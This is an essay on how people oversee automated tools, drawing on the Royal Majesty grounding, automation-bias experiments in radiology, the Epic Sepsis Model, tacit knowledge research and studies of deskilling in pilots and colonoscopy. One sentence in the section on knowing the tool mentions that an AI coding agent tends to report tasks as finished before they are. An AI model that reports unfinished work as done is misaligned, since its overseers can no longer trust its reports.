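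The depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes earlier. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting.

Radar does not depend on GPS, so the radar target was independent evidence when it appeared on the screen. It stopped being independent when the chief officer used the GPS position to decide which buoy it was. A second source helps only if the operator works out what it shows before consulting the first, or at least asks what else it could mean.

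On earlier voyages, losing the GPS signal had usually set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump, so the absence of both was also reassuring. The officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of the small letters on the receiver, which Wiener and Curry had called primary/backup inversion in 1980. The NTSB attributed the grounding to overreliance on automation and to other causes, including poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. It described the technical part as a single-point "silent" failure, and wanted future bridge systems to compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their positions differed.

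### Following a tool and trusting its silence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems that it does not flag. The Royal Majesty's officers seem to have shown it, but we can't tell from the accident what they would have done with a different display. Experimenters can vary the advice and see what changes, and most of the recent experiments are in medicine.

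Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. These gaps overstate the harm from bad advice because they also include the help from good advice. The experiment had no condition in which radiologists read the same images without suggestions.

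*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include such a comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. Experience thus fully protected readers in this small study but only partly in the mammography experiment.

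Missing what the tool doesn't flag is a different problem, because the operator has no wrong suggestion to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 cases alone, then read the same cases six weeks later with commercial AI software. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on points in the image slightly less often, down from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

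The same readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% when working alone. So with the AI they called fewer cases suspicious in both groups, and part of the loss on missed cancers may have come from a greater reluctance to call any case suspicious, which a hit rate alone would not reveal. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the study can't separate this change from the effect of seeing them a second time.

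Warning people about the problem does not reliably solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received AI suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six written cases, while the other group received the suggestions unaltered. The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and the group given the altered suggestions reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect. Sánchez also mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians believed it came from an AI or a human expert. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly a general weakness in how people take advice.

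To measure how much evidence people lose by deferring to a checker, Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation test its reviewers alone, the checker alone, and then both together. If the two sources are independent and people use them fully, the first two d'² values add up to the third. Suppose the combined score in the earlier example were 7.5 instead of the expected 8.96. Detection would be 86%, five percentage points below what the evidence allows. The organisation couldn't tell from the shortfall alone whether people were deferring to the checker or the two sources overlapped. A checker that gives only a pass or fail would also cause some shortfall, because a verdict carries less information than a graded score.

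### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and some of this is rational. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and considers a miss as bad as a false alarm, should demand stronger evidence of a fault when faults are rare. Take a reviewer with a d' of 3, about what Gan and Gan's reviewers have with their checker. To minimise mistakes, this reviewer should use a threshold that catches 93% of the faults if half of all cases are faulty, but only 49% if one case in a hundred is, although the reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones equally well in both situations. The reviewer should use a lower threshold if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in safety work.

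A lower threshold is hard to sustain, however, because it produces more false alarms. If one case in a thousand is faulty, a system that catches 91% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises about 55 false alarms for every fault it finds. After enough of these, an operator will start to assume, nearly always correctly, that the next alarm is false too.

Bainbridge noted that attention soon fades when almost nothing happens on a display. The manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the oversight next, which leaves open who would notice a fault in the automatic overseer. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable GPS might have convinced the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks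 by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, and had probably seen very few malfunctions.

The experimental figures are difficult to apply to real work because the advice was wrong far more often than it is in actual screening. It was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and in nearly half of the eye-tracking cases. Patients will encounter fewer errors than these numbers suggest. But readers who see the software fail once in several hundred cases have less reason to doubt it than those who see it fail every few minutes, so they may be even more likely to miss an error.

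### A sepsis model that failed silently

The GPS receiver at least displayed "SOL" and "DR". In a *silent failure*, a tool malfunctions without warning and its output still looks normal. Gan and Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an unnoticed failure reduces detection. If their checker got stuck at the reading it typically gives for sound work, and reviewers kept giving it as much weight as before, detection would drop from 91% to about 9%. Reviewers who knew the checker had failed and relied on themselves would still catch 50%.

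The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez summarises a later external validation, which compared the model's output with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of stays without sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.5, the same as the untrained baseline in Gan and Gan's example. The area under the curve, another common measure, was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

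Hospital staff had used the model routinely without realising how weak it was. They saw its alerts one patient at a time, and a single false alert is unremarkable because any warning system produces some. Missed cases were even harder to notice because they produced no alert, and a doctor who finds sepsis at the bedside has no particular reason to check whether the software had flagged it first. Somebody had to collect thousands of cases and compare the scores with the outcomes to get the overall figures, because no amount of care with individual patients would have produced them.

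The validation covered a single health system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the model had got worse there or had never worked well. Repeated testing would distinguish the two. Gan and Gan propose periodically testing a checker on its own, using new cases from current work with known answers, and adding planted errors where real ones are too rare. A falling d' would show that the checker had lost information, perhaps because the work had changed, before any visible failure.

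### When a tool does improve detection

The best evidence that people can detect more with tools than without them comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening in which radiologists had AI support. With AI support, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

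Sánchez reports the results of all three published analyses. The AI-supported procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial also counted cancers found between screening rounds, since detecting more cancers at screening would be a doubtful gain if others were missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which rules out a substantial increase but does not establish a reduction.

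MASAI's final analysis also shows that screening with AI was better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women, rather than just more likely to flag both. It caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The value of d', which measures this ability to distinguish, was about 3.0 with AI and about 2.8 without it. Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers after introducing AI, though women were not randomly assigned. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

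In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study, an AI system detected 25% of the cancers that would otherwise have been found between screenings or at the next one. The AI probably helped because it supplied evidence that the human readers lacked. Two radiologists with similar training may well overlook the same things in an image. Software trained on different examples has a better chance of detecting what they miss, although it reads the same image and can't make up for a bad one. Two AI models may also miss the same things, so replacing both readers with software would not necessarily preserve this advantage.

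How easily people can check a tool's output also matters. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the form of the output explains the contrast with mammography, though nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at that spot again, whereas a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning behind it.

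## What tacit knowledge contributes and where it fails

In Gan and Gan's example, a single number represents a reviewer's trained skill, which adds to the evidence from a checker. In real operators, much of that skill is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules. A mechanic may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. Because the mechanic's ears do not depend on the pump's sensors, what the mechanic hears can be independent evidence of a fault. But tacit knowledge is hard to record in an inventory like the one for the MD-80, and its loss is hard to notice.

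### Polanyi and the blind man's stick

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of cycling. People who ride well usually can't say how they keep their balance, and some have an entirely wrong idea of it. They must know how to make the right movements, since they make them, but they know those movements only as parts of riding.

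Polanyi explains this with two kinds of awareness. A person has *focal* awareness of what they are attending to and *subsidiary* awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he will miss the stroke. Similarly, we recognise a face by relying on features we couldn't list, and any description we gave would fit millions of other people.

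People can also stop noticing the tools they use. Someone finding their way blindfolded with a stick at first feels it jerking against their palm. With practice, they feel objects at the far end and stop noticing the pressure on their hand. Something similar presumably happens with instruments. An experienced pilot glances at the altimeter and thinks "we're low", without thinking about the altimeter.

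This makes skilled work fast but complicates oversight. Polanyi holds that nobody can rely on a tool and examine it as an object at the same moment, although people can switch between the two. An operator who is using a gauge to follow the level in a tank is not inspecting the gauge. A blind man notices at once if his cane snaps, because the sensations in his hand stop making sense. But if a gauge freezes at a plausible level, its reading still makes sense, so nothing draws the operator's attention back to the gauge.

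Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi overextended the findings of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive wholes. An account of operators needs only the narrower claim about skill and recognition.

### Which tacit knowledge someone could write down

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it remains unspoken. The physician Stephen Henry and the philosopher Charles Lowney reviewed the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). The examples from operating work below illustrate the three kinds.

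*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because nobody asked for it or they never noticed having it. For example, a night-shift operator knows that one valve needs a second push to close and could write this down, but doesn't mention it because everyone on the shift knows.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and its limits. A pilot landing in gusty wind makes dozens of small corrections by feel. Engineers can describe these corrections in equations and build an autopilot that makes them, so the knowledge can in principle be made explicit. But a pilot who studies the equations still can't land the aircraft without practice, so writing the knowledge down helps the autopilot's designer much more than the pilot who has to take over from it.

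*Collective* tacit knowledge depends on social context. When the airliner near Miami was losing height unnoticed, a radar operator asked its crew an ambiguous question. To recognize such a question as a warning, a pilot has to know how controllers normally talk and which questions would be unusual. Collins argues that no set of rules could fully capture this kind of knowledge, because people must judge when each rule applies. Henry gives the example of a flow chart for diagnosing rashes, which is useful only to a doctor who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn and so knows when to use it.

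Collins also thought that machines lacked collective tacit knowledge, a claim that is harder to maintain now that language models handle vague questions well. But the models learned to do this from examples, and nobody has extracted a complete set of rules from them, so the point about rules may still stand. According to Lowney, Collins counts building a machine that performs a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. By that standard, building a neural network that recognises failing pumps makes the mechanic's knowledge explicit, even if nobody understands how the network works. Lowney objects that a mechanical process is not knowledge until somebody interprets it. An operator who has to manage without the network needs knowledge closer to Lowney's standard, because they cannot use a skill that exists only inside a broken machine.

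As Henry points out, all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. An operator who says "you just get a feel for it" may be describing a trick that could be written on a card or a skill that takes ten years to learn.

### What operators lost and gained in the pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes what happens when operators lose the sensations their skill depends on. It draws on interviews and observation in several workplaces that were introducing computers, including three paper mills.

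Operators in the mills had learned to judge pulp by feeling and smelling it. One boiler operator used to listen to the boiler and look at the colour of the fire to decide what to adjust. After computerisation, the operators worked in control rooms. At the mill the book calls Piney Wood, they sat in front of screens with coloured numbers and graphics. The work was cleaner and safer, but many felt they could no longer see or touch what they were working on, and at first they distrusted the data.

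In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones reconstructs Zuboff's theory of what operators had to learn instead, which she called *intellective skill*. It combines abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator who used to squeeze the pulp now sees a figure for its thickness. They have to connect the figure with something in the plant, work out from other figures why it has changed, and decide what to do. One operator said the biggest problem was knowing what a number meant, and thought people had to know this before they could trust the technology.

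Operators who got past this stage often began to see trends, relations between distant parts of the process, and underlying causes that they could not have found by walking around the mill. Zuboff expected this skill to become tacit too. Operators would at first work out the meaning of the data deliberately, and later recognise it without effort, which would free their attention for less routine problems.

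However, operators who became fluent with the screen could lose the ability to judge problems by looking at the mill floor. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, reports that some operators who had learned to rely completely on the computer could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it also appeared on their screens.

This may matter for oversight because, as Zuboff (1981) observes in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, people find it hard to challenge a computer's information when they have no experience of their own to judge it against. Some of the office workers in the paper did extra work to keep such a check. Staff at a bank branch went on writing paper tickets after a new system had made them unnecessary, because they wanted something they could hold to be sure that the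 system was correct. A data analyst repeated calculations by hand, which almost doubled the time each report took. This extra work produced independent evidence, though managers may have seen it only as resistance to change.

Zuboff's evidence is mostly what people said about their work. She did not count how many faults the mill operators caught before and after the move, so we can't tell from her study whether they became worse at detecting faults overall. They may have missed more of the faults that people smell or hear and caught more of those that show up as a slow trend.

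### Recognising that something is wrong

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how tacit knowledge helps people under pressure. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The researchers expected the commanders to have compared at least two options, but most had considered only one. A commander would recognise the situation as a familiar type and so know a likely course of action, which cues to watch and what to expect next. The commander then imagined carrying out the action and changed or dropped it if it seemed likely to fail. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*.

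Tacit knowledge helps with detection by giving people expectations. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a lieutenant who led a crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, with little effect. The living room was hotter than a small fire should have made it, and oddly quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about, and the floor had muffled its noise. He did not work any of this out at the time, and later attributed the decision to extrasensory perception, but he knew how a kitchen fire should look, feel and sound, and this one didn't match.

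Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) found something similar among nurses in newborn intensive care units. Some nurses recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but when the researchers took them through particular cases in detail, they identified a range of signs. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

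Interviews about memorable cases show that tacit knowledge can supply evidence before any instrument does, but not how reliable that knowledge is. People remember a hunch that saved a crew much better than one that caused a needless evacuation, so these interviews collect mostly correct hunches. Calculating d', a measure of how well someone distinguishes danger from safety, would also require the false-alarm rate.

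### Where tacit knowledge runs out

An operator can use tacit knowledge only if they can perceive the cues it depends on. Polanyi mentions the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs but recognised him in a film of him walking. Fuchs's knowledge of the man had not changed between the two tests. Similarly, a mill operator who can judge pulp by touch may be a novice at monitoring it on a screen. Cameras and microphones can restore some of the lost cues if the designer knows which ones people were using.

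An operator also can't put tacit knowledge in a handover message. Polanyi argues that all instruction leaves a gap that learners must bridge themselves, because definitions of things in the world must end by pointing to examples. An operator going off shift can write "boiler running rough", but this helps only a colleague who knows what rough sounds like. A message can transfer settings, known faults and recent events, and it may help the receiver apply tacit knowledge they already have.

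People are also bad at reporting their own tacit knowledge. Polanyi cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they picked the wrong ones. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* distinguishes clues that we could notice if we paid attention to them from clues that we cannot experience at all, such as the contraction of our own eye muscles. Interviews can recover only the noticeable ones. The nurses' cases show that questioning people patiently helps. Replaying the work also helps. When Henry and colleagues showed doctors and patients videos of their own consultations, most of the comments were about things the participants had failed to notice at the time.

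The loss of tacit knowledge is even harder to detect in an interview. An operator who never knew which sound helped them recognize a failing pump can't report that they have stopped hearing it, and may be as confident as ever. Researchers therefore have to measure performance to find out whether pilots or physicians have lost skill.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even when no skill has been lost. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors in intuitive judgement, set out to find where they disagreed and found they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular cues to what is going on and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients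 were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and made his predictions come true by infecting them.

Supervising a reliable machine only partly meets these conditions. An operator sees thousands of hours of normal running and may develop an excellent sense of what is normal. But real faults are so rare that the operator gets almost no feedback on what different faults look like or which odd noises are harmless. The operator's feeling that something is wrong is therefore probably more trustworthy than their feeling that they know what it is.

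This also limits how much tacit knowledge helps with faults nobody has met. The lieutenant recognised only that his picture of a kitchen fire was wrong, not that the fire was in the basement, and leaving the house was a safe response to almost any explanation. A pilot whose aircraft behaves strangely in flight can't leave and has to reason about the cause. Familiar patterns may even hinder that reasoning if the new fault resembles an old one.

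Sometimes a skill stops working because the thing it applies to has changed. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes this in medicine. Doctors learn to recognise diseases until the categories shape what they notice. Precision medicine now regroups patients by molecular differences, predicted risk or likely response to treatment, sometimes before they have any symptoms. A doctor may still recognise the classic form of a disease but find nothing familiar in a patient whose only abnormality is a trace in a blood test. Germenis makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often this causes errors. A comparable change in a mill would be a new raw material whose feel is misleading about its quality, a problem that practising the old skill would not solve.

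### The case for checklists and models

Given these limits, tacit knowledge may be overrated. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas and statistical rules across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The ground proximity warning system prevented crashes that experienced pilots had not seen coming. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, the model alone outperformed the physicians, including those who could consult it. Even a checklist, which is much simpler, reminds an interrupted crew of a step they would otherwise have skipped.

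Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better than people where cues are weak, because an algorithm applies them consistently, and where the environment is highly predictable, because people's attention lapses. An organisation can also test and correct explicit checks more easily than a veteran's hunch. Some failures of oversight could have been prevented without intuition. On the Royal Majesty, an officer could have prevented the grounding by properly comparing two position receivers and acting on the difference.

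Somebody chose cases to which the formula applied, and the comparisons leave out that step. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who did much to establish the superiority of formulas, gave a well-known example of the exception. A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which doesn't take it into account. Similarly, a checklist for an engine failure is useless to a crew whose engine is fine but whose sensor has failed, as in the Nord 262 that ditched off Los Angeles. Someone has to notice the mismatch before the crew can choose the right checklist.

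People who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and so lose the accuracy the formula would have given them. A second tool can also detect that the first no longer applies, as when a second receiver exposes a false position. But designers build such checks for failures they have thought of. For other failures, the only warning may be an operator's sense that the situation doesn't fit the procedure's assumptions. It seems reasonable to let the tool decide in ordinary cases, and to treat a strong sense of mismatch as a reason to look for independent evidence, not as a diagnosis.

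### Knowing the process and knowing the tool

Operators develop tacit knowledge of their tools as well as of the process they oversee. They know that a gauge lags after a cold start, that one alarm goes off on humid days, or that an AI coding agent tends to report tasks as finished before they are. They may not be able to list these quirks, and in daily work they have little reason to separate knowledge of the tools from knowledge of the plant or the software itself.

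The difference between knowing the process and knowing the tool matters when something fails. An operator who knows how pulp behaves can still use that knowledge after the screen goes dark, if they can get to the pulp, but knowing how the screen behaves is then useless. Knowledge of the tool can also do harm while the tool is still running. The Royal Majesty's officers had an accurate but limited feel for how their equipment behaved when it lost the GPS signal, so the quiet bridge reassured them. For them, knowledge of the process meant knowing which lights should be visible from the Boston traffic lanes.

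Still, operators can sometimes detect a silent failure only because they are familiar with the tool. If a level reading always flickers slightly, an operator who is used to the flicker may notice when it stops, even though the number looks normal. This familiarity helps only while the tool behaves as it did before. A new gauge may be steadier by design, so the lack of flicker would no longer suggest a fault. A supplier may replace an AI model with a version that makes different mistakes, and a reviewer who has learned where the old one went wrong will keep checking the same places.

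Two operators can perform equally well in routine work even if one understands the process through the screen and the other has only learned what the screen usually looks like. A simulator test could distinguish them by presenting a familiar disturbance on an unfamiliar display. The operator who understands the process should be slower than usual but still able to work out what is happening, while the one who knows only the display will have little basis for a diagnosis.

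## Evidence on the loss of unaided skill

An operator who can't diagnose a fault on an unfamiliar display may have forgotten how the process works or may never have learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes three ways that relying on a tool can weaken people's unaided performance. In *deskilling*, people lose a skill through disuse. In *never-skilling*, they fail to acquire a skill because the tool does the work that would have taught them. In *mis-skilling*, they learn the tool's errors and repeat them when working without it.

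Suppose an operator predicts tank levels badly when the predictive model is down. If the operator predicted them well before the plant had the model, the problem is deskilling, which a comparison with an old test score would show. If the operator has always had the model, the problem is probably never-skilling, and it is more useful to compare the operator with colleagues who learned without it. An operator who predicts too high whenever the tank is nearly full, just as the model does, may be mis-skilled. An average score could hide this error if the operator's other predictions are accurate.

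### Skills left unused

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 data points from 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. After a year or more without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4). A person who was average before the break would then do worse than about 92% of the group had done originally. (Here d measures the change in performance, not the sensitivity d'.) Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones.

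The figure is a reason for concern about operators more than a forecast of how much skill they will lose. A captain with 20 years of hand-flying has far more skill to lose than someone who learned a task for an experiment, and a person who supervises a machine still sees the process every day. A study of airline pilots examined whether watching the process slows the loss.

Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they had. With only the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to use the instruments to work out where to steer. With everything off, they also had to mentally keep track of where they were and where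 they should be going. The researchers also made the airspeed, altitude and heading displays fail, and asked the pilots every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task.

The pilots in Casner's study still scanned their instruments and handled the controls reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer, and although they usually noticed when an instrument looked wrong, they were poor at working out what had failed. Casner's team thought that pilots may retain these thinking skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Pilots who let their minds wander while the autopilot flies get little practice at tracking position or diagnosing failures.

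The study tested sixteen pilots only once, so it can't show what any of them could do earlier in their careers. Casner told Inside Science that airlines don't really teach pilots how to plan an investigation of a fault. Pilots may therefore be weak at troubleshooting partly because they never learned it, and more practice at hand-flying would not fix that.

Hand-flying skills can also deteriorate. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots on long-haul fleets, who make few landings a month, held the path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with Casner's findings, since a skill can be "reasonably well retained" and still be measurably less precise. Bainbridge expected a similar decline in process operators, with their timing deteriorating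 first. Pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, so other differences between long-haul and short-haul crews may account for part of the gap.

### The drop in Poland

Most of the direct evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and, while drawing it back out, looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

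Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the roughly three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the roughly three months after it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

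Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. The analysis could not adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was missing from the records of 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

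A heavier workload might also have made the doctors hurry. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect detection. Zhou adds that the detection rate was low to begin with. Doctors in the United States have a target of 35%, and it is unclear whether doctors who start at that rate would lose as much.

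The results with the AI switched on don't help in choosing between these explanations. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. A healthier group of patients would produce this drop, but so would deskilling, since the software can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view.

Weak evidence suggests that the doctors had changed rather than the patients. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Healthier patients should have had fewer of these too, whereas less attentive doctors would presumably miss mostly small, flat growths. But the averages are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to support a firm conclusion.

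Even if the doctors did change, they may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. If that habit carried over to days without AI, patients would be no better off than if the doctors had lost the skill, but the doctors might need a reminder to look carefully rather than retraining to recognise flat adenomas.

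The Polish figures also make it less certain how much the software helps. Within the later period, AI appears to have increased detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Detection with AI was no higher than detection in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had been using it at other times.

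### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, giving 4,712 cases. They tracked performance over time with a running total that shows, case by case, whether a doctor is finding more or less than expected.

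Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced improved in the rooms without it, and those who had started below 25% stayed about the same.

Measuring over three years instead of three months could keep a brief dip while doctors got used to the software from distorting the trend. But doctors also learn from thousands of ordinary examinations in that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Pairing patients doesn't solve this, because it makes the AI and non-AI groups similar but doesn't do the same for the patients of 2021 and 2023. The study had no doctors who went without AI throughout, so nobody knows how much the good doctors would have improved without it.

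Even the pairing may have worked less well than it seems. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the software might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. Okumura thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the researchers had not measured. That is plausible, but it would mean that the study had a case-mix problem of its own.

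The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. It contrasts this result with a decline in Poland that it describes as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics did before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

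| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors performed detectably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three improved.

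The Norwegian study's finding of no detectable change does not rule out a sizeable one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one, so a moderate loss of around 20% in the odds would be compatible with both studies. The results for the inexperienced doctors are even harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The examinations in that phase also took place on average about two years after the doctor's first one in the study, and the experience gained in that time could easily hide a loss.

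The tests also differed in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, perhaps because doctors who know that no help is coming start looking properly again. If so, an operator would be most vulnerable in the first hours of an unexpected outage, which the Norwegian study was not designed to examine.

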